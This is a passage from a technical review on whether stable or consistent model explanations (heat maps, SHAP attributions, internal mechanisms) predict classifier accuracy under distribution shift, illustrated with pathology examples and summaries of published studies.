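So a test that raises a false alarm in 5% of unshifted domains will detect a shift that changes only P(Y|X) exactly 5% of the time, no matter how many unlabelled patches are collected. The same proof applies to confidence scores, a network's internal activations and any reasoning that a language model writes before it answers, because the model computes all of these without the true label.

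The proof does not apply when the calculation uses labels. For example, influence functions can rank training examples by how much they affect the loss on a test case, and calculating that loss requires the test case's label. The calculation also uses labels when a tester explains the true class instead of the predicted one, sorts explanations by whether the predictions were correct, or retrains the model on new labels. But a tester who has those labels can measure accuracy directly.

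If P(X) changes as well, explanations may shift, but they can't contain more information about the difference between the domains than the inputs they come from. They can still be a convenient way to detect shift, because they leave out changes in features the model ignores. A feature with a weight of zero in a linear model always has an attribution of zero, however much its values change.

### The same explanations with worse predictions

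A model with two features illustrates the limit. Each patch is labelled +1 for tumour or −1 for normal, with equal numbers of each. The nuclei are crowded (+1) or sparse (−1) and match the label in 80% of patches. The stain is dark (+1) or pale (−1) and matches the label in 95%. Nuclei are the core feature and stain is the shortcut. The two features vary independently within each class.

A logistic regression, which adds up weighted features to get the log-odds of tumour, learns these weights from a large sample:

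w_1 = ln(0.80 / 0.20) = 1.386 for the nuclei,

w_2 = ln(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.944 for the stain.

The stain has the larger weight, so it determines every prediction, and the model is right 95% of the time. Both features average zero, so each feature's attribution is its weight times +1 or −1, and the attribution's size never changes.

The table compares the training hospitals with two new ones. At hospital A, stain is no longer related to the label. At hospital B, patches look exactly as they did in training, but the label always matches the nuclei.

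| | Training hospitals | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclei match the label | 80% | 80% | 100% |
| Stain matches the label | 95% | 50% | 77% |
| Mean size of the nuclei attribution | 1.386 | 1.386 | 1.386 |
| Mean size of the stain attribution | 2.944 | 2.944 | 2.944 |
| Both attributions have the same sign | 77% | 50% | 77% |
| Average confidence | 95% | 91% | 95% |
| Accuracy | 95% | 50% | 77% |

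At hospital A, the model does no better than chance, yet a tester who compared the features' average importance would find it perfectly consistent. The full distribution of each feature's attributions is also unchanged. Only the relationship between the two attributions has changed, and they now have the same sign in 50% of patches instead of 77%. A tester who checked for this change could detect it with about a hundred patches.

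But we can't tell from the joint pattern whether the change is harmful. Suppose the nuclei at another hospital no longer correlate with the label, while the stain still matches it 95% of the time. The two attributions would again have the same sign in 50% of patches, and every other statistic of the explanations would be identical to hospital A's, but the model's accuracy there would be 95%.

Hospital B is the case the proof covers. The inputs have not changed, so every statistic of the explanations is the same as in training. The model is right whenever the two features agree and wrong whenever they disagree, which happens in 23% of patches. Its confidence on those patches is 83%.

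### Different explanations with perfect predictions

Explanations can also change a great deal without any loss of accuracy. Suppose a patch contains tumour exactly when x_1 + x_2 > 0, where x_1 is the density of the nuclei and x_2 their size, both measured relative to the average. The model has learned this rule, so it is always right. The two features are independent and normally distributed. At the old hospital, the standard deviation is 1 for density and 0.1 for size, and at the new hospital these values are swapped.

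Each feature has a weight of 1, so its attribution equals its value. The average absolute value of a normally distributed variable with mean zero is about 0.80 times its standard deviation. Density therefore has an importance of 0.80 at the old hospital and 0.08 at the new one, while size has 0.08 at the old hospital and 0.80 at the new one. The ranking has reversed and the cosine similarity between the two hospitals' importances is only 0.20, but accuracy is still 100%.

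A worse model would have more consistent explanations. If a classifier used only density, density would account for all of the feature importance at both hospitals, but the classifier would be right on about 97% of patches at the old hospital and 53% at the new one. Selecting the model with the more stable feature ranking would therefore select the one that fails at the new hospital.

### Similar heat maps from unrelated networks

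Explanations may still help with step 4 if they expose a bad reason, as LIME did with the newsgroup messages, and someone acts on it.

In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues tested whether a network had learned a shortcut and whether heat maps showed it. They placed pictures of birds on sky backgrounds and dogs on bamboo forest, then trained a network to tell the animals apart. When shown backgrounds with no animal, the network predicted the animal paired with that background 97% of the time, so it had learned the shortcut. The heat maps emphasised the background, and for all 15 methods their structural similarity (SSIM) to a map of the relevant background was at least 0.78. But the researchers had built that map partly from each method's own attributions. Against a simpler target that gave the whole background equal credit, 13 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 and the other two scored below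 0.08.

Another of their tests is more worrying for anyone who compares heat maps between hospitals. They gave 190 small pictures of clothing to a network trained on clothing and to networks trained on something else, then compared the networks' heat maps for each picture.

| The other network's training data | Integrated Gradients, SSIM | Integrated Gradients, rank correlation | Plain gradients, SSIM | Plain gradients, rank correlation |
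|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.69 | −0.003 | 0.70 | 0.001 |
| Birds and dogs | 0.70 | 0.002 | 0.70 | 0.001 |
| ImageNet photographs | 0.67 | −0.002 | 0.57 | −0.002 |

The heat maps look alike even though the networks learned different tasks, presumably because the maps all follow the garment's outline. Their pixel rankings are unrelated, though a few other methods showed some correlation. An SSIM of 0.7 between two hospitals' heat maps would therefore not show that the maps reflect the same learned features, at least for pictures as simple as these.

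Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. Participants saw photographs, predictions and heat maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each model. The median rating was 3 or 4 for sound models, depending on the attribution method, and 2 or 3 for models that relied on the background. Most participants noticed that the heat maps for these weaker models highlighted the wrong part of the picture, but they did not firmly reject them.

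Participants did reject a model shown breeds it had not been trained on, because its predicted labels were visibly wrong. This is the situation closest to distribution shift, and the heat maps contributed little to their decision. The researchers point out that people may behave differently when they can't recognise the right answer themselves.

### Shortcuts nobody is looking for

In the bird and dog experiment, the researchers knew which shortcut to look for. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) studies the harder case, in which an engineer doesn't know that a shortcut exists. The team used photographs of dogs and X-rays of hands and knees, and added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They counted a network as relying on the shortcut if adding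 it to other images changed more than 85% of the predictions to that class, and as clean if the figure was below 10% for every shortcut and class.

The table gives SSIM values for networks that estimate bone age from hand X-rays, with the tag as the shortcut. The ideal map highlights only the tag. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over several noisy copies of an image.

| Comparison | Plain gradients | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
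|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut network's map of a tagged X-ray, and the ideal map | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Clean network's map of a tagged X-ray, and the ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Both networks' maps of an X-ray without a tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The clean network's maps also highlight the tag, although the tag hardly affects that network's predictions. With plain gradients on the dog photographs, the clean network scored higher than the shortcut network (0.76 against 0.71). A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that a model relies on it. None of the methods reliably revealed background blur, even when the researchers knew it was there.

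Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the bottom row that heat maps of ordinary X-rays would not alert the engineer. I find that row harder to interpret. By their rule of thumb, an SSIM between 0.2 and 0.4 is only weak similarity, so three of the four methods gave noticeably different maps for the two networks. But two clean networks with different random seeds might differ as much, and the engineer has no clean network for comparison. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some post-hoc explanations may be effective at detecting unknown shortcuts.

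The 2022 study also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate dog-breed classifiers from 1 to 5. Some saw only predictions, while others also saw SmoothGrad maps, the most influential training examples, or the results of TCAV, which measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept the user specifies. The table shows the median ratings of the models that relied on a shortcut.

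| What participants saw | Not warned about shortcuts | Warned about shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |

Explanations made people more cautious, but no group clearly rejected the faulty models without a warning, and only the TCAV group clearly rejected them with one. TCAV can test only the concepts someone thought to include, so it helps most when the tester already suspects the shortcut.

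### Importance that follows brightness and edges

The false alarms may occur because an explanation can assign importance to a conspicuous feature even if the network never learned to use it. The watermark experiment with cats and dogs showed this effect, and Clark and colleagues found a similar pattern with an edge-detection filter, which involves no trained network.

They then reversed the colour encoding, so that higher numbers meant darker pixels, and trained new networks. The pictures contained the same information, and the networks classified them about as well as before. For two of the five attribution methods, the watermark now lowered the importance they assigned to the area it covered, whether it had been useful, uninformative or absent during training. For Integrated Gradients, this happened in two of the three cases. These methods had been responding partly to the size of the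 numbers that encode the pixels.

Changing the brightness of whole pictures gave similar results. Clark and colleagues darkened half of the animal pictures and brightened half of the vehicle pictures in the training data. Networks trained on these pictures had an AUC of 0.97 on similar ones but only 0.64 when brightness no longer distinguished the classes. Four of the five methods assigned lightness more importance in brighter pictures and less in darker ones, whether or not the network had learned to use brightness as a clue.

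Clark and colleagues conclude that attributions mostly reflect how conspicuous a feature is in the test image. But an explanation can be correct to give an uninformative watermark high importance. Networks trained without watermarks had an AUC of 0.90 on ordinary pictures and 0.87 when half the pictures of each animal carried one, so the watermark affected their outputs. A faithful explanation should show that effect, even though the networks never learned to use watermarks to tell the animals apart. The study also used absolute values, which don't show whether the watermark pushed a prediction towards "cat" or "dog". It tested one type of network with each method's default settings, so other combinations may do better.

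### A case in which heat maps helped

Attributions have nevertheless helped researchers find real shortcuts. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, copied the approach behind several published COVID-19 detectors. They took 112,120 X-rays without COVID-19 from one American hospital and 408 with it from an online collection. Many of the 408 had been cut out of scientific papers. A model could therefore use any systematic difference between the two sources as a clue to the diagnosis.

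The networks did well on new X-rays from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from a region of Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish data also did poorly on the other collection, even though the positive and negative X-rays in the Spanish data came from the same region.

DeGrave and colleagues considered other explanations for the drop. Simpler models did not generalise better. The definition of a positive case also differed, since the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests and some of those patients might have had no visible signs of disease. But the drop remained when they counted only X-rays in which a radiologist had noted evidence of COVID-19.

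They then made heat maps with Expected Gradients, a version of Integrated Gradients that averages over many baseline images. Some maps highlighted the lungs, and many highlighted the letters that mark the left or right side of the body, the edges of the image or the patient's shoulders. The researchers also trained a generative network to make negative X-rays look positive and vice versa. The network changed the lungs, but often also the side markers and image borders.

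Side markers are conspicuous, so a heat map might highlight them even if the network ignored them. The strongest evidence therefore came from editing the images. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The network's odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative image and fell about 280-fold for the positive one. Of 1,000 random patches of the same size, no more than four had a larger effect on either image. Moving the shoulders in a negative X-ray to the top of the picture, where they tended to be in positive ones, raised the odds about 700-fold.

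In this study, external tests showed that there was a problem, heat maps suggested a cause, and edited images confirmed it. Recognising that a letter in the corner has nothing to do with pneumonia also took radiological knowledge. The consistency of the heat maps did not help find the problem. A network that relied on side markers at every hospital could have produced very consistent heat maps.

The study also shows that external tests can miss shortcuts. Patient positioning differed between positive and negative cases in both collections, and networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both. A detector could use such clues to score well at a new hospital without recognising the disease. DeGrave and colleagues therefore recommend explanations as well as external tests before clinical use. This is a good reason to use attributions to look for possible shortcuts,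 but the experiments with background blur showed that a heat map with no sign of a shortcut does not rule one out.

### People who carry an explanation over

Users may also apply a familiar explanation to a new domain without any test of its consistency. In *Transferable XAI*, Wang, Zhang and Lim (2026) taught people how an AI weighed factors such as age and blood sugar in one task, for example predicting diabetes. The participants then had to predict the AI's output in a related task, such as predicting heart disease.

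In interviews with 16 students, those who got no explanation for the second task tended to reuse the explanation from the first. One student did mental arithmetic with the old weights, although the AI used different ones for the new task. In separate interviews with 14 students, the task stayed the same but some input factors changed. Some participants applied the old weights to the new factors because the new factors appeared in the same position on the screen as the old ones.

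Wang and colleagues designed an explanation that shows how each weight changes between tasks. In their example, when the task changes from diabetes to heart disease, the weight of body mass index stays about the same, the weight of age increases 1.6 times, and blood sugar has a smaller effect in the opposite direction. In an experiment with 400 people, participants understood the second task best overall with this format, although some of the interviewed students had found it complex.

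Understanding here means predicting the AI's output, not judging whether it is correct. The domains were also different tasks or sets of factors, not the same task on shifted data. If a hospital uses a tumour classifier without changing its weights, the old explanation may still describe the model accurately. But its users would need to know which features still predict cancer among their own patients, and finding that out requires labels for those patients.

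## Testing whether consistent explanations predict correct answers

No measure of explanation consistency can detect a shift that changes only the labels, so consistency can't predict correctness under every shift. It may still do so under the shifts that hospitals usually see, such as new stains and scanners. A tester can measure both on cases with known labels and check whether one predicts the other.

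The link can exist at three levels. At each level, consistency has to beat a simpler measure, the baseline.

| Level | Question | Baseline to beat |
|---|---|---|
| Single predictions | Are predictions with stable explanations correct more often? | The model's confidence |
| Whole models | Do models with more stable explanations do better on new data? | Accuracy on the original data or on a few labelled new cases |
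| Whole domains | Does accuracy fall more where explanations change more? | An accuracy estimate that needs no labels |

A classifier can be more accurate on images with stable explanations at every hospital, yet less accurate overall at the hospital where more explanations are stable. Suppose one hospital's heat maps are stable for 60% of patches, and the classifier is right on 95% of those and 85% of the rest. At a second hospital, heat maps are stable for 90% of patches, and the classifier is right on 75% of those and 60% of the rest. At both hospitals, the classifier is right more often when the heat map is stable. But its overall accuracy is 91% at the first hospital and only 73.5% at the second.

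### A thousand labelled patches

Suppose a hospital scans each slide on two scanners and counts an explanation as stable if the two heat maps of a patch overlap enough. Pathologists then label 1,000 patches.

| | Correct | Wrong | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable explanation | 630 | 240 | 72.4% |
| Unstable explanation | 70 | 60 | 53.8% |
| All patches | 700 | 300 | 70.0% |

A stable explanation raises the chance that a prediction is correct from 70% to 72.4%, which would hardly change what a doctor does. An unstable one lowers it to 53.8%, which matters more but applies to only 130 patches. If pathologists rechecked those 130, they would find 60 errors, compared with about 39 in 130 patches chosen at random. The other 240 errors have stable explanations.

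The AUROC is the same measure as the AUC, but here it shows how well explanation stability separates correct predictions from wrong ones, rather than tumour from normal tissue. If we draw one correct and one wrong prediction at random, the chance that only the correct one has a stable explanation is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. The chance that both are stable or both unstable is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, and these ties count half. The AUROC is therefore 0.18 + 0.37 = 0.55, only slightly better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

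With 1,000 patches, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.525 to 0.575, so the link is probably real but weak. With 100 patches, it would run from about 0.47 to 0.63, and the tester could not tell whether there is a link.

### Why confidence is the baseline

Every classifier of this kind already gives a confidence score with each prediction. Checking stability takes at least one more run of the model and the explanation method, so it is worthwhile only if stability provides information that the confidence score doesn't.

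In the example, the stability of the heat maps might add no information beyond the classifier's confidence. Suppose the classifier is confident about 740 patches, of which it gets 560 right, and unsure about 260, of which it gets 140 right. Heat maps are stable for all the confident patches and half of the unsure ones, regardless of whether the prediction is correct. These numbers reproduce the table, yet accuracy among the unsure patches is 53.8% whether or not the heat map is stable. Confidence alone has an AUROC of 0.60, and the heat maps don't improve it. A tester can check for this by comparing stable and unstable cases that have similar confidence.

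In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) ran this comparison for predictions instead of explanations. They altered each image in six mild ways, such as rotating it slightly or adding noise. Their consistency score combines how often the predicted class stayed the same with how little the confidence changed. Across 201 evaluations, the score was worse than plain confidence at finding errors on clean images in every family of models. For convolutional networks with frozen weights, its AUROC was 0.057 lower, and it took 8 to 15 times as much computation.

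They explain this with an inequality about logits, the raw class scores that a network converts into probabilities. The margin is the highest logit minus the second highest. An altered image changes the predicted class only if a rival's logit catches up with the top one. If the top logit changes by a and the rival's by b, ignoring signs, then a + b must be at least the margin. Since a + b is never more than √2 × √(a² + b²), a change of class requires

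margin ≤ √2 × ‖Δ‖,

where ‖Δ‖ is the length of the vector of changes in all the logits. With a margin of 3, the logits have to move by at least 2.12.

The classifier already provides the margin on the unaltered image, so consistency can add information only if, at a given margin, the logits move further for wrong predictions than for correct ones. Kalita and Singh found almost no such difference, with an AUROC of 0.515. They could also guarantee stability from the margin alone. For each image in an unlabelled set, they took the largest value of √2 × ‖Δ‖ over the six alterations, and they set a threshold that few of these values exceeded. An image with a margin above the threshold is then very unlikely to change class. This guarantee doesn't cover correctness, and it can fail under distribution shift because the logits may move further on new data.

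Consistency did help when something had corrupted the model's confidence. On small photographs with added noise, it detected errors better than the margin did, and the gain was larger for more overconfident models. It also distinguished clean images from ones an attacker had subtly altered, with an AUROC of 0.83 against 0.37 for confidence. A value below 0.5 means the model was usually more confident on the attacked images. But the gain under noise did not extend to other kinds of shift.

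Some wrong predictions were also very stable, especially in models that classify retinal scans. Part of the cause was label shift between the training and test sets, and correcting for it removed about 40% of the gap between accuracy and average consistency. A heat map contains much more than a predicted class, so these results don't establish that the same is true of explanations. But they show that a stability score can seem informative while mostly duplicating the confidence score.

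### Stable heat maps in adapted tumour classifiers

Bahumanya, Harshith and colleagues (2026) ran the largest direct test at the level of whole models in *Explanation Stability of Test-Time Adaptation in Computational Pathology*. They measured how test-time adaptation affects tumour classifiers' heat maps, AUC and calibration. This method adjusts a classifier to a new hospital by using the hospital's unlabelled slides to update the model, or only the rule that turns its output into a prediction.

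The researchers compared 17 methods, including no adaptation, on five networks: two convolutional networks, two transformers and a large model pretrained on pathology images. They adapted tumour classifiers separately to each of the five Camelyon17 hospitals, and classifiers of nine tissue types to a new group of patients with colorectal cancer. They did 2,958 runs in total, using five to seven random seeds.

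For each run, they compared heat maps of the same patches before and after adaptation, so this is a two-model comparison. Their Explanation Stability Index (ESI) averages six of the measures described earlier:

ESI = (SSIM + cos + ρ′ + IoU + (1 − KL) + (1 − EMD)) / 6.

Here cos is the cosine similarity, and ρ′ = (ρ + 1)/2 is the Spearman correlation ρ rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The IoU compares the top 20% of pixels in each map. KL is the average of the divergences in the two directions, and EMD is the earth mover's distance. The researchers used fixed caps to scale KL and EMD to run from 0 to 1. Identical maps have an index of 1, but unrelated maps would score well above 0. For two maps of random noise, the cosine similarity would be about 0.75, ρ′ 0.5 and the IoU 0.11, and these three terms alone add 0.23 to the index.

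The table shows six of the methods, with results averaged over all networks and datasets.

| Method | What it changes | ESI | Change in AUC | Change in ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T3A | The template for each class | 1.000 | −0.134 | +0.199 |
| LAME | The predicted probabilities | 1.000 | 0.000 | +0.027 |
| SICL | The confidence scores | 1.000 | 0.000 | −0.001 |
| CoTTA | The network's weights, continually | 0.900 | +0.001 | 0.000 |
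| Tent | Scaling parameters inside the network | 0.849 | +0.001 | 0.000 |
| BN-Adapt | Averages used to normalise features | 0.786 | −0.016 | +0.010 |

T3A made the classifier much worse without changing the heat maps. CoTTA changed the heat maps but had almost no effect on AUC or calibration.

Bahumanya and colleagues also counted 54 silent failures, runs in which AUC changed by less than 0.02 but ECE rose by more than 0.05. A hospital that monitored only AUC would miss these. LAME caused 31 of them and T3A caused 20. Each method had 174 runs, so silent failures occurred in about 15% of the runs with these two methods, compared with 3 of the 2,436 runs with the other 14 methods that adapt the model. SICL also had an index of 1.000 but left calibration almost unchanged on average, so the index does not distinguish harmless methods from harmful ones.

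T3A and LAME freeze the backbone, the layers that turn an image into features, and change only what happens afterwards. T3A builds a new template for each class from patches that the model classifies confidently. LAME adjusts the probabilities so that patches with similar features get similar predictions. A heat map based on the frozen layers won't reflect either change. But T3A changes how features lead to a class, so a heat map of its actual output should be able to change. An index of 1.000 therefore suggests that the maps describe the network without the new templates, in which case they explain the old classifier rather than the adapted one the hospital uses.

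The paper acknowledges that perfect stability is "partly expected" for methods that do not change the feature extractor. High stability is also partly expected for the three transformer-based models, because adaptation could change only a small part of them. Their average indices were at least 0.997, compared with 0.898 and 0.806 for the convolutional networks.

Across all runs, the partial correlation between the index and the change in ECE, controlling for the change in AUC, was 0.089, so more stable explanations went with slightly worse calibration. The p-value is tiny (0.0000013) mostly because there were so many runs.

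This benchmark gives stronger evidence against trusting stable heat maps than against worrying about unstable ones. The average AUC changed by no more than 0.002 for 14 of the 17 methods, so there was little harm for unstable heat maps to predict. BN-Adapt, which had the lowest index, lost some AUC. The KL divergence between the old and new heat maps also correlated at 0.33 with the size of the change in AUC. A large change in the heat maps may therefore be a reason to look more closely, which is how Bahumanya and colleagues suggest using the index, but this check would never flag T3A or LAME.

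### Detecting a shift from explanations

An alarm of this kind can also compare whole domains without adapting the model. Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2025), in *Explanation Shift*, built the Explanation Shift Detector for data in tables. It is a domain classifier that receives explanations instead of inputs:

1. Train the model on labelled data.
2. Compute SHAP attributions for held-out cases from the same distribution, and mark them 0.
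3. Compute attributions for the new, unlabelled cases, and mark them 1.
4. Train a second classifier to predict the mark from the attributions.
5. Measure its AUC on attributions kept out of its training. A value near 0.5 means no detectable shift, and a higher value means that the explanations differ.
6. Inspect the second classifier to see which features' attributions changed.

The detector does not respond to changes in features that the model doesn't use, but it can detect changes in the relationship between features. In one simulation, the model had learned the product of two features, and the correlation between them rose from 0 to 0.2. With 50,000 cases in each sample, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each input detected no significant change (p = 0.33 and 0.60), while the same test on the attributions gave p-values below 10⁻¹⁴⁷.

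In a related simulation, the researchers raised this correlation in steps and recorded how closely each detection method's score followed it. The table gives the Pearson correlation between each method's score and the true size of the shift. The second column shows results on real income data, where a model trained on records of white Americans was tested on data with a growing share of people from another ethnic group.

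| Method | Simulated shift | New group in income data |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation Shift Detector | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Distance between prediction distributions | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Domain classifier on inputs | 0.18 | 0.95 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on inputs | 0.01 | 0.99 |

(The income results are for a model made of boosted decision trees.)

The detector did well on both tasks, but the simpler method of comparing predictions did almost as well. The domain classifier on inputs may also have scored low because of the type of classifier used. For the simulated shift, the researchers used logistic regression on the raw features, which can't detect a change in only the correlation between them. A more flexible classifier might have done much better.

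On income data from different states, the detector measured the largest difference from the training data (California in 2014) for Puerto Rico in 2018, and the smallest for California in 2018. Place of birth contributed most to Puerto Rico's difference. These results can help an engineer decide where to look first.

The detector cannot identify a shift that changes only P(Y|X). It can also flag a shift when accuracy has not dropped, as it would for the earlier classifier that stayed fully accurate while the importances of nuclear density and size swapped. Mougan and colleagues state that their method cannot predict how much performance will fall. The correlations in the table measure how well each method tracks the size of a shift, not how much the shift reduces performance.

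Testing whether explanation consistency predicts accuracy would take many labelled domains. With five hospitals, a correlation between explanation change and accuracy loss is statistically significant only above about 0.88. Published studies can be far smaller. In *Learning Stable Predictors from Weak Supervision under Distribution Shift* (2026), a model of gene-expression data transferred well from one human cell line to another, and the order of its SHAP importances stayed the same. The order became less consistent when the data came from a later day. This fits the idea that consistent explanations go with successful transfer, but the model had only two features, so their order could only stay the same or reverse.

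### Estimating accuracy without labels

A hospital would often rather have an estimate of a model's accuracy than an alarm that the data has shifted. *On Orderings of Probability Vectors and Unsupervised Performance Estimation* (2023) describes estimating accuracy without labels as a problem for anyone who deploys a model where labels take too much time or money to collect. The main methods use confidence scores or agreement between models, and they are the baseline for testing whether consistent explanations predict accuracy on a whole domain.

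Average Thresholded Confidence, from *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022), estimates a classifier's accuracy in a new domain from its confidence on unlabelled cases. Using labelled data from the original domain, the tester chooses a confidence threshold so that the share of cases below it equals the error rate. The estimated error rate in the new domain is the share of new cases below that threshold. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 5% of patches at the old hospital, and 5% of patches there have a confidence below 0.60. If 18% of patches at the new hospital are below 0.60, the estimated accuracy is 82%. The paper reports that such estimates were effective for modern networks in a wide range of settings.

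The method assumes that the threshold stays valid, but a change in P(Y|X) can make it invalid. At hospital B in the earlier example, patches looked exactly as they did in training, so the method would estimate 95% accuracy when the true accuracy was 77%.

Agreement between models can be used in place of missing labels. *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles* (2021) uses a group of models to estimate accuracy and find individual errors. It also describes an earlier method that treats other models' predictions as the true labels. If those predictions are correct, the rate of agreement equals the accuracy. But models that rely on the same shortcut make the same errors. Two classifiers that both rely on the stain at hospital A would agree on every patch and be wrong on half of them.

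These estimates and the Explanation Shift Detector can all miss the same shifts, but the estimates give the hospital a number it can act on. To show that explanations add useful information, a tester would have to include the stability of explanations in such an estimate and show that this reduces the estimate's error on domains not used to build it.

### Ranking models from ten examples

With a few labels, a tester can measure accuracy directly, though only roughly. In *Assessing Out-of-Domain Language Model Performance from Few Examples*, Singhal, Forristal and colleagues (2022) asked whether attributions could do better than that rough estimate. They took several language models that performed similarly on familiar text and tried to rank their performance on unfamiliar text using ten examples.

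Their tests target known shortcuts. In one, the model has to decide whether one sentence implies another, and the shortcut is to answer yes whenever the second sentence appears inside the first. "The doctor near the lawyer slept" contains "the lawyer slept" but doesn't imply it. The researchers compared the models' attributions for the words that the two sentences share, and gave a lower rank to models that relied more on those words. Another test, PAWS, uses pairs of sentences that contain the same words in a different order, so a model that only checks for shared words wrongly treats them as paraphrases.

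The researchers fine-tuned copies of one language model with different small amounts of the unfamiliar text to get models of varying quality. They then drew several hundred samples of ten examples each and recorded how often each method ranked a pair of models correctly.

| Ranking method | PAWS | Second sentence is a run of words from the first | Second sentence is a clause of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
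| Accuracy on the ten examples | 88.7% | 90.6% | 81.6% |
| Average confidence | 9.2% | 40.4% | 52.8% |
| Best attribution score | 91.4% | 91.3% | 87.1% |
| Random guessing | 50.7% | 51.4% | 49.6% |

The best attribution scores beat accuracy by 0.7 to 5.5 points. They are most useful for comparing models with similar accuracy. In a simpler test with artificial shortcuts, two models had accuracies of 95% and 98%. Ranking them using ten labelled examples was correct 58% of the time, while ranking them by attribution score was always correct.

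Confidence ranked models badly, although it is hard to beat for judging single predictions on clean data. On PAWS it put models in the wrong order more than 90% of the time, probably because models that follow the shortcut give wrong answers with high confidence. A tester could reverse the ranking, but would need the labels to know that it should be reversed.

The best attribution scores also depend on prior knowledge, because each targets the shortcut behind its dataset. General-purpose scores, such as the difference between the two sentences' total attributions, ranked only 50% to 75% of pairs correctly. The researchers call accuracy on a few examples "a surprisingly strong baseline", particularly for a tester who knows little about the shift.

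The scores were less dependable for comparing models with different designs. Two general-purpose scores ranked 83% of these pairs correctly, compared with 61% for accuracy on ten examples, but each dataset had only three pairs. On PAWS, one of the two scores ranked some pairs correctly almost every time and another pair incorrectly every time. The attributions clearly differed between designs, but not always in a way that showed which model was better.

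Singhal and colleagues compared what the attributions highlighted with a known bad reason, much as a person does when spotting a suspicious heat map, so they did not test consistency. Chrysostomou and Aletras came closer to testing it by comparing the word rankings of a model trained on other text with those of a model trained on the target text. They reasoned that similar rankings should go with good performance. But training the second model requires labelled target data, which could be used to measure performance directly.

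### Predicting behaviour from a model's internals

In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that an account of a model's inner workings can count as an evaluation only if it is falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They cite a feature linked to refusals that researchers found using chat-formatted text but that did not carry over to ordinary web text. Several recent studies test whether such accounts are predictive by using a model's internals to forecast its behavior on unfamiliar inputs.

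Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to judge strings of brackets. Two rules fit the training data perfectly. One requires equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the other also requires every closing bracket to match an earlier opening one. The training data contained no strings like "())(", which passes the first rule but fails the second. All the models were at least 99% accurate on familiar strings, so it was impossible to tell from that accuracy which rule a model had learned.

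The researchers found that, on familiar strings, some models had attention heads that tracked where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones. These models usually applied the stricter rule to new strings. The attention patterns improved predictions of which rule a model would apply, even when the researchers already knew settings such as the number of layers.

The attention heads did not always cause the behaviour they predicted. When the researchers disabled them, they found that some had been suppressing the stricter rule. Explanations can therefore be useful for prediction even if they fail a fidelity test, just as a symptom can help a doctor predict the course of a disease without causing it. But to learn what the heads predicted, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues needed many models whose behaviour on new strings they could observe, which a hospital with one classifier does not have.

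*Certified Circuits* (2026) measures the consistency of circuits in image networks, where a circuit is a small part of a network that accounts for how it recognises a class. The researchers identified circuits on ordinary photographs and again on shifted ones, then computed the IoU between the two sets of components. Their method produced more consistent circuits than earlier methods. On two datasets, the largest gains in consistency coincided with the largest gains in accuracy, but two datasets are too few to establish a link. A third dataset, of unusual objects, was an exception, with highly variable results for the new and earlier methods alike.

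The strongest positive evidence concerns single predictions. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) study Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an eight-billion-parameter language model. In one task, the model has to say whether an item's price lies between two bounds. They first find the part of the model's activations that carries an intermediate result, such as whether the price is above the lower bound. They then copy that part of the activations from a new question into the model while it processes other questions that it is known to answer correctly. If the output changes as the mechanism predicts, the new answer probably came from the same mechanism as the correct ones.

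They call this counterfactual simulation. The table compares its AUROC with those of the best confidence score and a probe. The probe is a simple classifier trained to predict correctness from the activations at the end of the question.

| Task and shift | Confidence | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price between bounds, new currency format | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Working out who received an object, names in another language | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
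| Recalling facts, different examples in the prompt | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| Multiple-choice exam, distracting text added | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |

The probe had an AUROC of 0.955 on the price task before the currency changed, so it had relied on something that was no longer predictive after the shift. Counterfactual simulation was the best method in eight of ten shifted settings. Confidence remained competitive when the possible answers were few and fixed, as in multiple-choice questions. Its AUROC was still 0.931 on longer prompts in an instruction-following task.

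Counterfactual simulation is a strict consistency check. It tests whether the model still uses a mechanism that has produced correct answers before, by intervening in the model instead of comparing pictures. It requires many extra runs, a good idea of how the model solves the task, and a task that stays the same. Huang and colleagues changed only details that don't affect the right answer, such as the currency format, so a mechanism that was right before should still be right. If P(Y|X) changed, the same mechanism might no longer produce correct answers.

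## Training models to give consistent explanations

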